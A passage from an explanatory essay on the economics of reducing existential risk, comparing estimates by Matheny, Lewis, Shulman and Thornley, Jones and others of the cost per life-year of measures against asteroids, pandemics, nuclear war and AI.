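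These are good reasons to think the hypothesis unlikely, but as the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell replies in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), an unlikely hypothesis can still largely determine an expected value. Suppose we give a 99% chance that the background risk will stay at 1 in 6 and a 1% chance that it will vanish after this century. The expected number of later centuries rises from 5 to about 165, and the cost on Matheny's original odds falls from $8,000 to about $240. If the chance of the risk vanishing is only 1 in 10,000, the cost falls only to about $6,000. Chappell is right about the arithmetic, but a critic can still put the chance that low.

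One commenter on Chappell's post argued that this reply requires absurd confidence about remote centuries, because a vast future is possible only if the risk in almost every century is tiny. The commenter later withdrew the objection after working out that the expected future could be infinite even if the risk in the Nth century fell as slowly as 1/N. That is true in the limit, but the expected future grows very slowly as more centuries are counted. Over Matheny's 16,000 centuries, it comes to about nine later centuries, which would put his cost at about $4,300 per life-year.

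Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, questions whether a constant risk makes sense. Some dangers come from a transition, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, and may not recur if humanity survives it. The true rate is also uncertain. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the expected future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. Averaging the two rates first would give only about 1,800 years. Weitzman's case for declining discount rates uses the same reasoning.

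An argument that relies on a longer future needs extinction risk to fall further. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk per thousand years, at which humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion years but a 98% chance of lasting Matheny's 1.6 million. His shorter horizon makes his argument easier to defend than those that rely on a billion years or on settling the galaxy, though a risk of 0.001% per thousand years is still far below what the pessimists think we face today.

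### Does the population recover?

A long future may also hold fewer people than Matheny assumed. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and no more than 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born. If 30 billion people live for 80 years each, Matheny's cost per life-year rises from $2.50 to about $17,000, even without background risk.

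Alexandrie and Eden, whose 2023 paper became a book chapter in 2025, used population models to make a different objection. They granted that every good life adds the same value whenever someone lives it, and that most lives will probably be in the far future. But they denied that the population must recover after a smaller catastrophe. If the 1% who survive Parfit's smaller war never become more numerous, the war prevents 99% of future lives as well as killing 99% of the people alive at the time.

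They compared catastrophes by dividing the percentage of all present and future lives lost by the percentage of present lives lost. Extinction has a ratio of 1, because it destroys 100% of both. Suppose a plague kills half of humanity, but the population recovers so quickly that only 0.1% of all present and future lives are lost. Its ratio is 0.002. If the population instead stays at half of what it would have been, the ratio is 1.

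The ratio measures how much good a donor's dollar can do only if a strong assumption holds. Alexandrie and Eden supposed that governments consider only the short run and divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each risk does the same amount of short-run good. A donor who cares about all generations then does the most good by giving to reduce the risk with the highest ratio. Governments have hardly behaved this way, as American spending on asteroids showed. Where they neglect a risk even by short-run standards, another dollar may do an unusual amount of good whatever the ratio is.

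Whether the population recovers depends on why people have children:

- **Social norms.** If families aim for a size that their culture sets, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. The loss is permanent, and the ratio is 1 for a catastrophe of any size.
- **Natural resources.** In Thomas Malthus's model, land and other resources limit the population. Survivors have more resources each, so they have larger families until the population returns to its old level. The ratio is below 1, and preventing extinction has the special importance that Parfit gave it.
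- **Wages and time.** In the model of Robert Barro and Gary Becker, a shortage of workers raises wages. Parents can afford more children, but the time they spend on them costs more in lost pay. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the population partly recovers if fewer than 13% of people die. Above 13%, the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the initial one, and the ratio is highest when about 35% die.

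The Malthusian model fits modern societies badly, because birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. It could become relevant again if groups with large families come to dominate the population, or if machine labour expands until it runs short of energy or land.

A catastrophe that destroys capital along with people gives a simpler result. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half of all factories, houses and machines. Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages do not change and, in the Barro-Becker model, neither does the number of children per person. The population stays at half of what it would otherwise have been, and the ratio is exactly 1. By this measure, preventing such a war is as good a use of the next dollar as preventing extinction.

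The same logic applies to saving lives. Alexandrie and Eden imagined spending $5,000 on malaria nets to save one person and $40,000 on that person's share of the world's capital. If this keeps the world's population proportionally larger forever, and 10^24 people are still to come, each $100 spent adds about 275 billion lives, around 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics. Alexandrie and Eden warned readers not to take the number literally, since it requires the Barro-Becker model to hold forever and the plan may be politically impractical. The calculation also combines two incompatible futures. An estimate as large as 10^24 assumes that people might fill the space available to them, but resources would limit such a population, so it would recover from a smaller catastrophe. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledged that such futures might dominate the expected value even if they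 are unlikely.

They therefore conclude only that other projects may do as much for the long run as preventing extinction. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* defends a similar view for other reasons, including doubts about how far people's moral views will converge over time. Neither argument raises the cost per life-year of Matheny's asteroid system.

Whether the population would recover matters more for the refuges he favoured. If 5,000 people came out of a refuge and their descendants only ever replaced themselves, the refuge would preserve one two-millionth of the future lives he counted. Its value would depend almost entirely on the survivors having larger families. They might well do so, with a whole planet's farmland to themselves and little reason to keep the habits of modern cities.

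## From 2018: AI risk and calculations that count only people alive now

The disputes about background risk and recovery matter much less to someone who thinks it is no loss if future people never exist. On this view, when a couple decides not to have a child, there is no one for whom things have gone badly. Philosophers call such views person-affecting because they hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The Effective Altruism Forum article *Ethics of existential risk* cites the philosopher Jan Narveson's 1973 work as an example.

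On such a view, extinction is still terrible for the people it kills. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated what preventing it would be worth to them alone. The 7.6 billion people then alive had a mean age of 38, and world life expectancy was 70.5 years:

7.6 billion people × 32.5 years = 247 billion life-years

Lewis assumed a 1% chance of extinction this century, or 1 in 10,000 each year, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes a hundredth of that risk. Under these assumptions, each year of the project saves about 247,000 expected life-years, at roughly $4,000 each. When he let the inputs vary, the mean cost per life-year was $9,200, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. That compares well with health spending in rich countries, but the best global health charities save a life-year for about a hundredth as much.

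Matheny's asteroid system is less cost-effective. If only those 247 billion life-years count, it would save 123,500 of them at $162,000 each, even if the asteroid were due immediately. The main difference is the probability, which is 1% in Lewis's example and one in a million in Matheny's. Someone who counts only living people therefore has reason to look for dangers more likely than asteroids.

The timing of the danger also matters more on this view. Lewis pointed out that the same project would be worth less ten years later, because some of the people who counted in 2018 would have died and their replacements would not count. He thought the risk was probably lower then than it would be later in the century, which would make his estimate too favourable. A broader person-affecting view, which counts everyone alive when the disaster happens, avoids most of this problem. On an asymmetric version,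 future miserable lives count against an outcome but future happy lives do not count in its favour. One commenter on Lewis's post noted that someone who took this version seriously might even welcome extinction.

### A budget that voters would accept

Governments have another reason to leave future generations out of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that counting them in full demands far too much of the present generation. For example, at $100,000 per life-year, the 8 billion expected life-years from Matheny's asteroid system would justify paying up to $800 trillion for it, several times what the whole world produces in a year. Shulman and Thornley cite his article as an example of the mistake of counting all future lives and then applying a threshold taken from standard cost-benefit analysis.

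A government that followed this method consistently would have to raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care and parks. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, or maintain sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley expect that voters would soon vote such a government out.

They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. A ten-year US programme against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion, and they assume that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by 0.055 points,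 since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people:

0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 expected lives

181,500 lives × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The $7 million is the lowest value of a statistical life that the US transport department uses. The last line discounts the benefit at 7% a year, as if all of it came at the end of the decade. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so the programme is worth $517 billion to them alone.

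Most of these inputs are cautious estimates, but the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and to consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. The programme would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points, which is a thirtieth of the risk if Ord's estimates are right and a third if they are ten times too high.

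A second argument for preventing pandemics does not need such forecasts. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. AI has no comparable record, but it accounts for very little of the total cost. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. By their method, that sum pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by one part in 65,000.

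Refuges do badly in this kind of analysis, so Shulman and Thornley would fund them through altruistic willingness to pay, the amount citizens would give to uphold a moral commitment. There is some precedent, since the US justice department once counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. People's views on this seem fairly easy to change. In one survey, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences.

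Ord rejected the charge that longtermism demands too much. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit what a government may force its citizens to give up, just as those who think foreigners matter equally rarely want to give them everything. Ord also thinks extinction is especially bad even on views that don't count future lives, such as the view that each generation owes it to earlier ones to keep humanity going. His own proposal was modest. World spending on existential risks was less than a thousandth of a percent of output, and he would raise it at least a hundredfold, and perhaps eventually to 1%.

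The answer to Ord was that a government cannot work out from such arguments how much risk reduction it should require for each $1 billion. Ord is right that a longtermist can accept limits. But the budget then depends on where those limits are, and Matheny's formula doesn't include any.

### Discounting under current US guidance

The 7% rate in Shulman and Thornley's calculation comes from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing regulations, which set rates of 3% and 7% in 2003. A 2023 revision replaced them with a single rate of 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. In January 2025 an executive order, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed the budget office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version. That version lets agencies add a calculation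 at a lower but still positive rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. Britain, by contrast, cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% in 2026, as the University of York (2026) reported.

By Matheny's formula, the asteroid system costs $80,000 per life-year at a 2% discount rate, which meets his benchmark. It misses the benchmark at 3%, and at 7% it costs $280,000 per life-year, so an agency that follows the restored guidance would turn it down. Shulman and Thornley's programme passes even at 7% because its benefits arrive within a decade.

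### Jones's model of AI spending

Shulman and Thornley priced a particular set of projects, whereas the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much a society should spend on AI risk in total. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he started from the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He admitted that nobody knows whether that was the right amount.

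In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of the period there is a single chance that AI kills everyone, and spending on safety lowers it. The person should keep spending until the last dollar is worth as much in added survival as it would have been in consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this means:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

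Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones chose 0.01 as a cautious figure and took the risk to be 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In the full model, the effectiveness of safety spending depends on how much has already been spent. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which for the United States is about $4.7 trillion a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of them.

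None of this counts future generations. When Jones added a single future generation the size of the present one, the baseline rose to 29.5%.

In 33.1% of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In the baseline, the best amount would fall to zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending were five times less effective.

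The baseline result has a problem, however. Jones calculates that removing all of the avoidable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% a year for a decade costs 158% of one year's GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model treats ten years of income as a single unit when it counts the cost, but it values a life at about 120 times one year's consumption. If both are in years, the best amount in the baseline case is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones's answers are correct for risks ten times higher than the ones he attached to them:

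| Risk over ten years in Jones's model | Optimal share of GDP each year | Risk that justifies this share when both sides are in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 5% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 10% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 20% |

The same correction lowers the cautious 1.8% to about 0.2% if the spending continues for ten years, and it would also reduce the simulation average. Very large budgets are still defensible for someone who thinks the risk is high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those odds, the model's optimal spending is 8% to 16% of GDP if the danger falls within ten years, but not at the 1% risk that Jones presented as conservative.

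### Softer inputs than asteroids

The probability of an AI catastrophe, unlike that of an asteroid impact, comes from expert judgement. Shulman and Thornley note that machine learning researchers in an earlier survey gave quite different answers when the wording of a question changed slightly. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions a more basic assumption in work like Jones's, that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from ours, would harm people. Such work does not examine what incentives the superintelligence would have to harm or help them.

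The effect of spending is even harder to estimate. Jones had no data on it, so his simulations gave every value from 0% to 99% an equal chance. Greaves and MacAskill made an estimate for AI too, assuming at least a 0.1% risk of catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of the cases. With 10^14 future people, that saves 100 lives per $100, or 5,000 times as many as their figure for pandemics. A commenter on Lewis's post was more hopeful still, suggesting that $1 billion might remove 1% of a one-in-ten risk, which would save present lives at $125 each. The assumptions behind these calculations differ enormously:

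| Source of the estimate | Danger | Fall in the risk per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny | Asteroids | 1 in 40 million |
| Jones, baseline, first $1 billion | AI | about 1 in 9 million |
| Lewis | All extinction risks, for one year | 1 in 1 million |
| Shulman and Thornley | AI, pandemics and nuclear war | 1 in 400,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | AI | 1 in 100,000 |
| Commenter on Lewis's post | AI | 1 in 1,000 |

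The three estimates for AI alone differ by a factor of almost 9,000. Another commenter, who had helped to build a similar model, admitted that its figure for the effect of research was "just pulled from the air". Jones's figure is the lowest partly because he based it on what a whole year's GDP would achieve, which is little guide to what the first billion dollars would do. If there are a few cheap and useful things to do, they could be well worth funding even when the optimal spending in his model is zero.

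Actual spending is tiny by any of these standards. Shulman and Thornley estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on catastrophic risks from AI. In slides from August 2025, Jones called more than a thousand times that amount, $100 billion a year or a third of 1% of US GDP, "straightforward to justify". With a gap that wide, the model could be quite wrong and still justify spending more, but the gap doesn't show which projects would work.

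Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures the sacrifice in computing power instead of GDP. In his reference case, an AI company gives 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. He then asks how far extra safety research could lower the risk if customers may lose only a fixed amount of service, worth about two months' use. If the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety, most of it early on, lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan describes the starting chances as scenario inputs and does not estimate them. Because he fixes the sacrifice in advance, he does not need to put a value on a life, but he also cannot say whether two months of service is the right amount to give up.

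### Does fear of extinction lead people to prevent it?

Jones's formula implies that people should spend more on safety when they believe the risk is higher. *The Paradox of Doom* describes an opposing effect. In its model, people face two risks, their own death and the extinction of everyone. A purely selfish person treats them alike, since either would end her life. Someone who cares about her descendants is less troubled by her own death than by extinction, because her children could still enjoy what she saved for them if she alone died. In a population of constant size with no other reason for impatience, the discount rate equals the risk of extinction, so believing that this risk is higher makes people less willing to invest in anything that pays off later, including safety.

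The model includes an exception for cases where people believe that a particular measure will work, because they then expect the risk to fall. The effect is weak anyway for a danger that comes once and soon. If the chance of extinction this decade rises from 1% to 10%, the chance of being alive to enjoy later benefits falls from 99% to 90%, but halving the risk becomes ten times as valuable. Impatience matters more for slow projects such as basic research, and for dangers that continue for centuries, as in Thorstad's model.

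### Matheny's place in the later work

The documented links from Matheny's article to this work are modest. Jones cites the article alongside Posner's book as an argument that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid existential risks. Shulman and Thornley cite it as an example of what not to tell governments. Lewis took his assumption about what $1 billion could achieve from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who had taken their count of future life-years from Matheny. None of them credits him with drawing attention to AI.

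In 2019, after directing IARPA, Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI and national security. He worked on technology and security policy in the White House from 2021 and became president of RAND in 2022. In March 2023 he testified to a US Senate committee about the challenges AI poses for national security.
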